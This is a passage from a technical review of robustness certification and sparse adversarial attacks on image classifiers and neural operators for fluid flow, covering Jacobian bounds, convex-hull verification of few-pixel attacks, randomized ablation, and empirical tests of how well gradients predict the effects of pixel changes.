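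The result is still only a bound on the worst case. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries is equivalent to MaxCut, and therefore NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer. RecurJac runs in polynomial time. On a network with H layers, it takes at most H times as long as an earlier non-recursive algorithm, but in some tests its bounds were around a hundred times smaller.

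The largest network they tested was a ten-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 7,808 hidden units. Bounding how fast its outputs could change around one image took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core. Two versions that work forward from the inputs took one hour and five hours, because they repeat the procedure for every input instead of every output. For the networks of Roy and colleagues, which have far more outputs than inputs, working forward would need far fewer repetitions than working backward.

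### When a pixel can take any value

Regional bounds work best when the region is small. Zhang and colleagues certified networks for handwritten digits against changes to all the pixels at once. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the certified budget against the closest rival class averaged 0.023 per pixel for an undefended three-layer network and 0.116 after training on adversarial examples. The corresponding averages for a four-layer network were 0.021 and 0.074. All of these budgets are small compared with the change in a one-pixel attack, which can move a pixel across the full scale.

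As the region grows, more hidden units may switch on or off, so RecurJac has to allow for more combinations of slopes. Zhang and colleagues found that the bound eventually levels off at a value that assumes the worst combination of slopes anywhere in the input space, and so no longer depends on the image. This value is still far smaller than the common estimate that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices.

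Part of this looseness comes from the shape of the region. RecurJac was designed for regions such as boxes, in which every pixel can change at once. A box with ε = 1 contains every legal image, but a three-pixel adversary can reach only a tiny fraction of them. For example, each pixel of an all-grey image can move by 0.5 in either direction. If a first-layer unit has 784 weights of size 0.05, moving all the pixels can change its input by up to 19.6, while moving three can change it by at most 0.075. If the unit's input is 1 at the original image, the unit stays active under any three-pixel attack, but it could be active or inactive within the box.

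We can therefore tighten RecurJac for sparse attacks by giving it ranges computed over the sparse set. The later steps remain valid because they use only the possible slopes along the path. We can easily compute a first-layer unit's range exactly, because its input is linear in the pixels and the worst case is a sum of the k largest contributions. For deeper layers, we need linear bounds on the units before them.

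### Bounding the network with linear functions

Linear bound propagation encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −2 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.6(z + 2). Substituting such lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the original inputs that never exceeds the network's margin on the allowed set. If the minimum of this function over that set is positive, so is the margin, and no allowed change can alter the label.

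Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, minimise these functions over sparse changes. Suppose the linear function has weights w_i and pixel i can take values from a_i to b_i. The most that pixel i alone can lower the function is

D_i = max( w_i (x_i − a_i), w_i (x_i − b_i) )

D_i is never negative, because one of the two products is always at least zero. The minimum over all k-pixel changes is the function's value at x minus the sum of the k largest D_i. For colour images, we add the contributions of each pixel's channels before sorting.

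This is the same top-k selection we used for the gradient of a linear margin. However, this linear function is a proven lower bound on the true margin, whereas one built from the gradient can lie above or below it. Selecting the k worst inputs is therefore sound, however large each change is.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with three inputs, each between −1 and 1, of which the adversary can change two. The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and one hidden unit receives 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 there. The three contributions are 1.4, 3 and 11.55:

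| Set of changes | Amount subtracted | Lower bound for the unit |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs, anywhere in the box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| Any two inputs | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| A weighted ℓ1 limit, without the box | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The box gives a lower bound of −1 on the network's output, so the verifier can't show that the output is non-negative. The top-two selection raises the bound to 0.05, which proves it.

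### The convex hull of sparse changes

The set of k-sparse changes isn't convex, because the midpoint of two one-pixel changes usually alters two pixels. But a linear function has the same minimum over this set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull is the overlap of two simple shapes. The first is the box of legal values. The second contains the points where the inputs' moves, each measured as a fraction of the distance to the limit it moves towards, sum to at most k. For example, an input that moves from 0.7 to 0.3, in a range from −1 to 1, has moved 0.4/1.7, or about 24%, of the distance to its lower limit.

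The main step of the proof is to show that every corner of the overlap is a k-sparse change. Suppose a point in the overlap has a coordinate that has moved only part of the way to its limit. If the fractions moved sum to less than k, we can move that coordinate slightly in either direction and stay in the overlap. If they sum to exactly k, some other coordinate must also have moved part of the way, because k is a whole number. We can then increase one fraction slightly and decrease the other by the same amount, or do the reverse. In both cases the point lies midway between two other points of the overlap, so it isn't a corner. At a corner, therefore, every coordinate is either unchanged or at a limit, and at most k have changed.

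Using the limit on the fractions without the box gives a set with almost the same volume as the hull, only about 0.002% larger with 20 inputs and two changes. But its bounds are much looser, because a single input can move k times as far as its legal limit. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests with more than four altered pixels, even the full box gave better results than this set.

The theorem also helps explain why linear bounds fail on networks that are robust to sparse attacks. If every step uses only linear functions, the proof covers the whole hull, including dense changes that no sparse adversary could make. With 1,024 pixels and k = 20, the hull contains images in which every pixel has moved about 2% of the way to black or white. If one of those images fools the network, the proof must fail, even if no 20-pixel change can fool it.

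### What verifiers can now prove

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how often linear bounds were enough to prove robustness to one-pixel changes. They added the top-k selection to GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, and applied it to the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. They used an exact verifier to count how many images were actually robust. The linear bounds worked well on one small network, but did not prove any images robust for four of the others.

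Verifying attacks that change more pixels requires splitting the problem into parts. Checking every set of four pixels in a 784-pixel image separately would take 15.6 billion runs. CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, instead chooses larger sets so that every group of k pixels lies inside at least one of them. For each set, it tries to prove that changing only those pixels cannot change the predicted label. If a proof fails, it splits that set into smaller ones.

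The original CoVerD lets all the pixels in a set change at once. With the top-k selection, GPUPoly can take into account that only k of them may change, so it can prove the result for larger sets, and fewer sets may be needed. By a counting argument, covering every group of four pixels takes at least 68,000 sets of 50 pixels, but could in principle take only about 4,000 sets of 100.

At the largest pixel count tested for each network, the new bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures leave out images on which the original version always reached its five-hour limit. One of the digit networks had three such images, and the new version settled each in 1.2 to 2.5 hours. All of these runs used eight A100 GPUs. The gain was small on the ConvBig network, where the slowest image took 216 minutes instead of 252.

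The table combines the one-pixel test with the results for the largest pixel counts. The last column covers the first ten test images, excluding those the network misclassified. "PGD" marks networks trained on adversarial examples.

| Dataset and network | Robust to one pixel | Proved by linear bounds alone | Largest k tested | Proved robust at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 200 PGD | 97 | 94 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
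| MNIST, ConvSmall | 95 | 36 | 5 | 8 of 9 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 93 | 57 | 6 | 6 of 9 |
| MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 94 | 43 | 5 | 8 of 10 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 94 | 0 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 75 | 0 | 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 83 | 0 | 4 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall PGD | 61 | 0 | 3 | 5 of 9 |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The 6 × 200 network is fully connected, with 200 units per layer, and the others are convolutional. The verifier showed that a successful attack exists for every image it did not prove robust, except one Fashion-MNIST image for which it reached the time limit.

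These proofs allow the altered pixels to take any legal value, so they cover the harder kind of sparse adversary. But they still cover far fewer altered pixels than tests of attacks do. For CIFAR-10, the verifier handles three pixels on a small network, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacks larger robust networks with 20 pixels.

Networks with few inputs should be easier to verify. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen consider it infeasible to check every set of k pixels separately when k is above 2. A digit image has about 307,000 sets of two pixels, while the networks of Roy and colleagues have only 171,700 sets of three inputs, and each input can move only within a limited range. Their number of sets would therefore be manageable, but the verifier would also have to handle their architectures and bound an error spread over thousands of outputs.

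### Certificates from random ablation

Random ablation gives guarantees for larger images without a Jacobian. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify many copies of an image, each with random pixels hidden, and take a vote. An altered pixel can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If each copy keeps 45 of 784 pixels, eight altered pixels can affect about 38% of the copies on average, so a class with more than 88% of the votes will keep its majority. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. It applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network given the whole image. The median certificate covered 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for a method from the same year that used random noise. On MNIST,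 the median attack needed to change more than 31 pixels to succeed, so the true limit for a typical image lies between the certified 8 and the number the best attack needs.

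## Measurements on image classifiers

Verifiers can prove robustness to a few altered pixels on small networks. For larger image classifiers, researchers have mostly measured the remainder instead of bounding it. They change an image, run the network, and compare the result with the Jacobian's prediction. In two studies from November 2026, researchers did this with very different changes, tiny ones to whole images in one study and single pixels set to extreme colours in the other.

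### Tiny changes to the whole image

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can change before the Jacobian's prediction fails. They tested seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for a classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the size of a change as its root mean square over all pixel values, in grey levels, which are single steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. For each image, they looked for the smallest change at which either the mean squared effect differed from the prediction by more than about 10% or the average cosine between the true and predicted effects fell below 0.9.

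The median image reached that point at 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels in random directions, depending on the encoder. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels introduces an error of about 0.29. The prediction failed at smaller changes along the leading singular vector, the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest effect. For four of the seven encoders, the median there was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest change tested.

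The tolerance also allows a large error. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, so if the true and predicted effects have the same length, the remainder is about 45% as long as the prediction. For the encoder ResNet-50, the cosine criterion usually failed first, at a median of 0.15 grey levels.

These changes alter every pixel, but they can be converted into sparse changes of the same Euclidean length. At ImageNet resolution, 0.15 grey levels corresponds to a length of 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. Changing each channel of one colour pixel by 0.13 gives the same length, as does changing each channel of ten pixels by 0.04. Turning one pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73, equivalent to 1.1 grey levels over the whole image. If sparse directions behave like random ones, the Jacobian of ResNet-50 predicts the effect of changing ten pixels by a few hundredths fairly well, but predicts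 the effect of full pixel changes poorly. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test sparse directions, however, and an adversary would choose sensitive pixels, for which the prediction may fail at smaller changes.

The Jacobian's first-order prediction can be too low or too high, depending on the direction of the change. In random directions, the true effect at first exceeds the prediction. The excess peaks between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels, where the median squared effect is 1.3 to 8.0 times the predicted one. Along the leading singular vector, the true effect is below the prediction from the start, and at about one grey level it has at most 18% of the predicted length. A bound based on the largest singular value therefore greatly overstates the effect of a change of that size in that direction. For ResNet-50, the Jacobian predicts no effect in at least 98.6% of the input dimensions, but for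 most images, changes of about one grey level in such directions move the features as much as the Jacobian predicts for a typical random change.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested predictions of classifier scores, using two published methods. DeepFool, which SparseFool uses to find a nearby decision boundary, takes a first step that would carry every image just past the boundary if the classifier were linear. On four ImageNet classifiers, that step changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, although its median size was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. The gap between the two classes' scores typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. DeepFool then recomputes the gradient and steps again, and its final perturbation was typically within 0.6% of the length of the shortest one in the same direction that changes the label.

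The other method, ODIN, detects unfamiliar images. It moves every pixel value by 0.357 grey levels, following the signs of the gradient of a confidence score. The score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

The evidence on adversarially trained networks looks contradictory. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found that such networks stay close to their linear approximation throughout the radius used in training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the largest first-order error of the loss within a fixed distance of an image, and reports that the loss becomes more linear as training uses more attack steps. But when Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained against attacks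 of limited Euclidean length, the first-order prediction still failed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, about the same as without adversarial training.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different things. The two older studies used the absolute error, which shrinks when a network becomes less sensitive. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the true effect with the predicted one. The typical predicted effect shrank about 41-fold across their range of training budgets, so the absolute error could shrink by the same factor without any gain in relative accuracy. A guarantee depends on the absolute error because that error has to fit within the margin.

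### Setting single pixels to extreme colours

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures the sparse case directly on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet classifiers. The researchers ran a simpler version of the paper's gradient-guided swap search, stopped it just before step 1,000 and took 64 images per model on which it had not yet succeeded. For each image, they ran the network once for every pixel the search could add to the altered set, and once for every altered pixel it could restore. They used the gradient to choose each added pixel's colour, setting every channel to 0 or 1.

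The first column of numbers in the table gives the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true changes in margin when the search adds a pixel. The next two columns give rank correlations, which ignore the sizes of the effects. The last column gives how often the recommended colour was the best of the eight extreme colours, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

| Models | Size of effect, added pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of altered pixels | Best colour |
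|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| Standard CIFAR-10 model | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks | −0.29, −0.13 | −0.24, −0.17 | −0.15, −0.14 | 13%, 11% |
| Four robust ImageNet models | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |
| Standard ImageNet model | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |

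The predicted sizes are almost useless here. Even a correlation of 0.28 means the predictions explain only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. On the two models trained against sparse attacks, larger predicted gains tend to go with worse results.

An attack that uses the gradient to choose pixels would pick those with the largest predicted effects, so the errors for those pixels matter most. The next table gives the average change in margin from adding a pixel in the top 0.1% by predicted effect, and from adding one in the lowest-ranked group. A negative change helps the attack.

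| Model | Top 0.1%, predicted | Top 0.1%, true | Lowest group, predicted | Lowest group, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust to small changes per pixel | −0.461 | −0.072 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust to small Euclidean changes | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.049 | −0.013 |
| Robust ImageNet ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Robust ImageNet ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

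On the CIFAR-10 models, the gradient overestimates the effect of the top-ranked pixels by a factor of five or six, but they are still better pixels to perturb than the rest. On the ImageNet models, adding a top-ranked pixel to the perturbation makes the image harder to misclassify on average, and a pixel from the lowest-ranked group would hinder the attack less. The gradient on these models is least reliable at the pixels where it is largest.

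The size of the move explains much of this. On the first CIFAR-10 model, the average remainder for a top pixel is 0.389, or 84% of the prediction. If the margin curved at a constant rate, a move one-tenth as large would have a predicted effect of −0.046 and a remainder of 0.004, or 8% of the prediction. A ranking that fails for full pixel changes could therefore work well at ε = 0.1, although kinks in the network could make the remainder fall more slowly.

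### What the gradient still gets right

The gradient's sign is more reliable than its size. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the sign gave the best extreme colour two to three times as often as chance. If errors in the three channels were independent, each channel's sign would be right about 64% to 71% of the time. The search accepted pixels with the colour given by the sign 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as pixels with a random extreme colour. On ImageNet the advantage was only 6% to 22%, and on the two models trained against sparse attacks, the colour given by the sign did worse than a random one.

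The sign is useful, but far less accurate than one might infer from ODIN's 97.8%. ODIN adds up tiny effects from 150,528 pixel values, so many individual signs can be wrong without reversing the total, whereas a sparse attack depends on three signs at one pixel.

The gradient is sometimes much better at ranking pixels the search has already altered than at ranking pixels to add. The score for an altered pixel is the predicted rise in the margin if the pixel is restored to its original colour. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between this score and the true rise is about 0.64, while the correlation for adding pixels is at most 0.12. Using the score to choose which pixel to restore, rather than choosing at random, made the resulting rise in the margin 35% to 37% smaller.

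This difference may arise because the altered pixels vary more in their true effects. The search kept them because they helped, some of them a great deal, whereas most of the 50,000 unaltered pixels in an ImageNet image have almost no effect. Ranking thousands of pixels that barely differ is harder than ranking 50 that differ widely. The size of the move can't explain the difference, because restoring a pixel can be as large a change as altering a new one.

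On CIFAR-10, this ranking is more reliable for the models on which the gradient-based attack works better than random search. The rank correlation is at least 0.36 on the five models where sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), which follows the gradient at every step, is more effective than the random search Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS is more effective.

### Do the effects of two pixels add up?

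The same study tested additivity by running the network with one pixel added, with another restored, and with both changes. Across the sampled pairs, the correlation between the sum of the two separate effects and the joint effect was 0.95 on the standard CIFAR-10 model and 0.98 to 1.00 on the other 16 models.

All three effects are true changes in margin, so errors in the gradient's estimates don't affect this comparison. The result suggests that those errors come mostly from curvature as a single pixel changes, and less from interaction between pixels. It gives no information about the cross-terms between the Jacobian's columns, because the margin is a single number.

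However, a correlation near 1 does not rule out substantial interaction. If every joint effect were half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be 1. The correlation can also be high because one of the two effects is much larger than the other. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, restoring a random altered pixel raises the margin by 0.27 on average, while adding a pixel from the lowest-ranked group changes it by only 0.005 on average. If the effects of restoring pixels had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the effects of adding pixels had a standard deviation of 0.03, adding a random interaction with a standard deviation of 0.03 would still give a correlation of 0.99, even though the interaction would typically be as large as the effect of adding the pixel.

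The test also covers only two moves at a time. Twenty altered pixels form 190 pairs, so small interactions could add up. Neighbouring pixels may interact more than distant ones, and a random sample contains few neighbours. The measured additivity is good evidence that a search can consider the two halves of a swap separately, but much weaker evidence that we could measure 20 pixels one at a time and sum the results.

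### Late in a search, only hard images remain

The correlations in the table probably understate how well the gradient works on an ordinary image, because every image in the sample was still correctly classified after nearly 1,000 steps of attack. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the full attack leaves only 3% to 12% of test images correctly classified, so the images in the sample are unusually resistant.

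The search had also already tried many of the most promising changes. It favours pixels with high gradient scores, so the high-scoring pixels left unaltered include many that it tried and rejected.

Earlier measurements support this explanation. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the search accepted gradient-guided swaps 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. On the three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, the ratio fell from 1.2–2.2 to 0.5–0.8, so by then the search accepted gradient-guided swaps less often than random ones.

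These gradients were also computed at images with many pixels already at extreme colours, so they are not a direct test of the Jacobian at the clean image, which our bounds use.

### How attacks perform when they trust the gradient

GreedyPixel fixes its pixel order at the clean image and never revises it, so it gives a rough test of the clean image's gradient. In this comparison it could use only the top k pixels. GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search) is the study's own swap search. The table gives the percentage of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For sPGD, the table uses the better of two versions on each model.

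| Attack | Nine robust CIFAR-10 models, k = 20 | Two models trained against sparse attacks, k = 20 | Five ImageNet models, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel (order fixed at the clean image) | 48–69% | 74%, 83% | 19–59% |
| sPGD (new gradient each step, accepts every step) | 6–15% | 75%, 81% | 4–31% |
| Sparse-RS (no gradient, accepts by true loss) | 6–18% | 35%, 61% | 5–40% |
| GRS (new gradient, accepts by true loss) | 3–12% | 35%, 58% | 3–26% |

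Ranking pixels once, at the clean image, is clearly a poor way to choose 20 of them for full-range changes. Bad gradients don't explain the whole gap, though, because GreedyPixel also cannot replace a pixel that turns out badly, while the other attacks can revise their choices over 10,000 steps. The sPGD results suggest that the gradient is much more useful when an attack keeps recomputing it. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, sPGD does about as well as the random search, even though it never checks whether a step has helped.

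To test the value of checking the true loss before each swap, the researchers made GRS accept every proposed swap. The attack then failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images, across five CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. Removing the gradient from an earlier version of GRS lowered its success rate by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on the same five CIFAR-10 models, which suggests that this attack depends considerably more on the true loss than on the gradient.

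Accepting every step weakens some attacks more than others, however. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, GRS normally leaves 4.6% of images unbroken and leaves 26.1% when it accepts every step, but sPGD also accepts every step and leaves only 9.4%. GRS proposes many poor swaps because it is designed to reject them. Its drop of 9 to 29 points therefore doesn't measure how much gradient-based attacks in general would gain from checking the loss.

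Following the ranking too closely also makes GRS weaker. On two robust ImageNet models, adding pixels at a temperature of 1 instead of the usual 4 raised the share of images that GRS failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0%. A few pixels have extremely high scores on these models, so even at a temperature of 2, the search effectively chooses among about two pixels out of 50,126.

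On the two models trained against sparse attacks, the gradient appears useless or misleading in every measurement of individual moves. Yet on one of these models, GRS breaks more images than Sparse-RS, by 3.4 percentage points, and removing its gradient-based choices makes it weaker. This discrepancy remains unexplained, but the gradient may help on easier images or at earlier steps, which the measurements do not cover.

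Even the strongest single attack misses some vulnerable images. On the CIFAR-10 model where GRS alone leaves 4.6% of images unbroken, combining it with Sparse-RS and both versions of sPGD leaves 3.8%.

### Spreading a fixed total change

Under the linear model, the best way to spend an ℓ1 budget is to put the whole change on the most sensitive input, moving to the next only when that input reaches the limit of its allowed range. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this strategy by capping how far three gradient-based attacks could move any single value. The total ℓ1 budget was 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet images, with values on a 0-to-1 scale.

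In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. At the tightest cap that met this condition, the median share kept was 97%. That figure is partly a result of selecting caps that kept at least 95%, so how low the caps could go is more informative. These caps reduced the largest change to any one value by a median of 80%. The effective number of altered values, calculated like d_eff but with the changes in place of the column norms, nearly tripled.

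Under the linear model, we can estimate how much such a cap should weaken the attack. A total change of 4 is enough to move four values across their full range, but with a cap of 16/255 the adversary has to spread it over at least 64 values. If the gradient entries of the 3,072 inputs are normally distributed, the average of the 64 largest is about 23% below the average of the four largest, so the cap would reduce the damage to the margin by the same percentage. If a few entries are unusually large, the reduction would be greater.

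A 23% smaller effect on the margin does not necessarily mean 23% fewer successful attacks. The uncapped attacks changed the label of 89% to 97% of the correctly classified CIFAR images, so the budget was probably larger than most images required. Saturation could also contribute. If a full-range move has only a fraction of its predicted effect, as on the CIFAR-10 models in the previous study, the adversary loses less by spreading the change over many small moves. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

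The attacks also differ in how well they search. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. The cap may have made the search easier by keeping each value closer to the range where the gradient is accurate.

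The capped attacks had to spread the change over more values to succeed. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network to 16/255, one attack's success rate fell to 47% and another's to 4%. When they applied the cap throughout the search, both reached 92%. An adversary who controls only three inputs cannot spread the change over more values, so the finding does not extend to k-sparse attacks with small k.

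Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks, one attack succeeded on only 8.65% of images but kept 97% of that success with a cap of 32/255. On networks trained against small changes to every pixel, the same attack failed to keep 95% of its success under any cap. The linear model may explain both results. Training against ℓ1 attacks penalises the largest gradient entries, which should make the entries more even, so that an attack loses little by spreading its change over more of them. Training against small changes to every pixel penalises the sum of the absolute entries, which can leave a few large entries that a concentrated attack can exploit.

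## A test on neural operators for fluid flow

Roy and colleagues' networks are *neural operators*, which map an input function (here, the conditions at the boundary of a heat exchanger) to an output field (the flow inside it). Because these networks predict a whole flow field, cross-terms between inputs matter in a way they don't for a classifier's margin. Engineers want to use such networks in digital twins, models that run alongside a plant and take in its sensor readings. A network makes a prediction in about two milliseconds, while the simulation it replaces takes 45 to 90 minutes. Roy and colleagues used only simulated data and did not test an operating plant.

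### The networks and the attack

The researchers ran 1,546 simulations, using 1,236 for training and 310 for testing. The 102 inputs are the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet and the heat flux (heating rate per unit area) at 100 positions along the wall. The 15,908 outputs are values of the pressure and three velocity components.

The four networks have similar accuracy, with average relative errors of 1.28% to 1.52% on the test cases. S-DeepONet has a recurrent encoder, and POD-DeepONet uses 32 fixed patterns. MIMONet and NOMAD encode all the heat-flux values at once and have no fixed patterns.

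The attack could replace one, three, five or ten inputs. An evolutionary search chose the inputs and their new values without using derivatives, so its choices are independent evidence about the Jacobian. The table gives each network's effective perturbation dimension, d_eff, and the attack's success rates against it at the 30% threshold.

| Network | d_eff | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Random changes, k = 1 | Random changes, k = 3 |
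|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The headline errors of 37% to 63% are the worst single case for each network. Successful attacks, including those that passed only a lower threshold, caused average errors of 24% to 42%. Roy and colleagues report using 310 cases for every rate, but several of their confidence intervals are as wide as 75 to 210 cases would produce, so some of the smaller differences between networks may be noise. The interval for S-DeepONet at k = 3, from 91.4% to 96.5%, is consistent with 310 cases.

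The random baseline shows that harmful changes are rare, but not that they are hard to find. The baseline used 50 trials per case, while the search could run the network thousands of times. A random single-input trial also has only a 2% chance of changing the inlet velocity or temperature, and nearly all successful single-input attacks changed one of those two.

### Which inputs the search chose

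If the first-order theory is right, successful attacks should most often change the inputs with the largest Jacobian column norms. For S-DeepONet, the correlation between an input's column norm and how often successful attacks changed it was 0.99, and both were concentrated on the inlet velocity and the last three heat-flux values. The correlation was 0.50 for MIMONet and 0.57 for NOMAD. For POD-DeepONet it was −0.47 across the heat-flux inputs, but that figure means little because those inputs have almost no effect, so it hardly mattered which of them the search changed.

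The correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that the Jacobian identifies the vulnerable inputs of S-DeepONet. It is weaker evidence about how much damage each one does, because a few large values among about 98 small ones can produce a high correlation even if the large ones are somewhat out of order.

Every successful single-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature, as did 79% of those on S-DeepONet. Roy and colleagues described the sensitivity of MIMONet and NOMAD as distributed because their d_eff is about 32, but one or two inputs can still dominate at that value. For example, if a model is 14.5 times as sensitive to each of the two inlet values as to each of the 100 heat-flux values, its d_eff is 32, yet the largest column norm is 64% of the root-sum-square of all the column norms. The guaranteed minimum, 1/√d_eff, is only 18%.

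### Recalculating the predictions

Roy and colleagues give the predictions of their two-factor formula, magnitude times concentration, only in words. The predicted error is "High" for S-DeepONet, "Moderate" for MIMONet and NOMAD, and "Low (capped)" for POD-DeepONet. The average errors they list beside these predictions follow that order, at 50%, 28%, 29% and 12%. The success rates in the same table don't, because POD-DeepONet has 25.2% while MIMONet has 20.4% and NOMAD 22.1%. (The rates for MIMONet and NOMAD also differ slightly or substantially from the 13.1% and 22.6% in the main results.)

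The case k = 1 can be checked numerically. The error from the best single input is at least the total norm (the root-sum-square of all the column norms) divided by √d_eff. However, Roy and colleagues report the same four figures as mean column norms in one table and as total norms in another. If they are means, multiplying by 102 gives the sum of the norms, and dividing that sum by √d_eff gives the total norm. The figures below are recalculated under both readings and are not results from the study. They give the guaranteed movement of the output per standard deviation of change in the best input.

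| Network | Published figure | If it is the total norm | If it is the mean norm | Observed success, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 0.00030 | 0.0300 | 24.5% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 0.00038 | 0.0188 | 17.1% |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 0.00041 | 0.0073 | 9.4% |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 0.00039 | 0.0072 | 8.6% |

If the figures are total norms, the theory predicts that MIMONet is the most vulnerable and POD-DeepONet the least, but POD-DeepONet was the most vulnerable in the test. If the figures are means, the predicted order matches the observed one.

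This match supports the theory only weakly. Four networks have just 24 possible orders, and MIMONet and NOMAD are too close to separate on either measure. The calculation also assumes that all four networks have outputs of similar length. More importantly, the column gives only lower limits on the norm for each network's best input. POD-DeepONet's norm must be close to 0.030, but MIMONet's could be anywhere from 0.0073 to 0.037. With the uneven profile described above, MIMONet's would be 0.026, which is above the lower limit for S-DeepONet.

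### Why three inputs break S-DeepONet

Neither reading explains the rise from 17.1% to 94.5% when the adversary can change three inputs instead of one. Under the reading that fits k = 1, the total norms are 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.039 for S-DeepONet, 0.040 for NOMAD and 0.042 for MIMONet. If the columns are orthogonal, no three-input change within one standard deviation can move the output further than the total norm. S-DeepONet could then do at most 30% worse than POD-DeepONet, and its results should be similar to those of NOMAD and MIMONet.

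Cross-terms offer a better explanation. The best single-input attacks on S-DeepONet that changed a heat-flux value caused an average error of 16.4%, while three-input attacks that changed only heat-flux values caused an average of 42.9%, 2.6 times as large. Three orthogonal columns of equal length would raise the error by a factor of √3, to 28%, and three parallel ones by a factor of 3, to 49%. An average cosine of about 0.64 between pairs of columns would give 42.9%. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different test cases and include only successful attacks. Interaction between the inputs could also contribute. But the attacks cluster on the last three heat-flux values, where large cosines are most likely.

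POD-DeepONet does the opposite, and its error barely increases between k = 1 and k = 10. Roy and colleagues say its 32 fixed patterns cap the error. Their proof doesn't support that explanation, because the number of patterns doesn't appear in the bound. A combination of 32 patterns can be as large as its coefficients allow. A simpler explanation is that only the two inlet values affect this network's output, so an adversary gains nothing by changing eight more values.

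### The size of the errors

Taken literally, the published norms are too small to produce errors of 25% to 50%. Even on the reading that gives larger values, the most influential input of POD-DeepONet moves the output by 0.030 per standard deviation. The search can move an input by at most about three standard deviations, which changes the output by about 0.09. That is a 30% error only if the output vector's length is 0.30 or less. The networks predict each field on a scale from −1 to 1, so a single value above 0.30 among the 15,908 would exceed that length. If the published figures are total norms, the gap is about 100 times wider.

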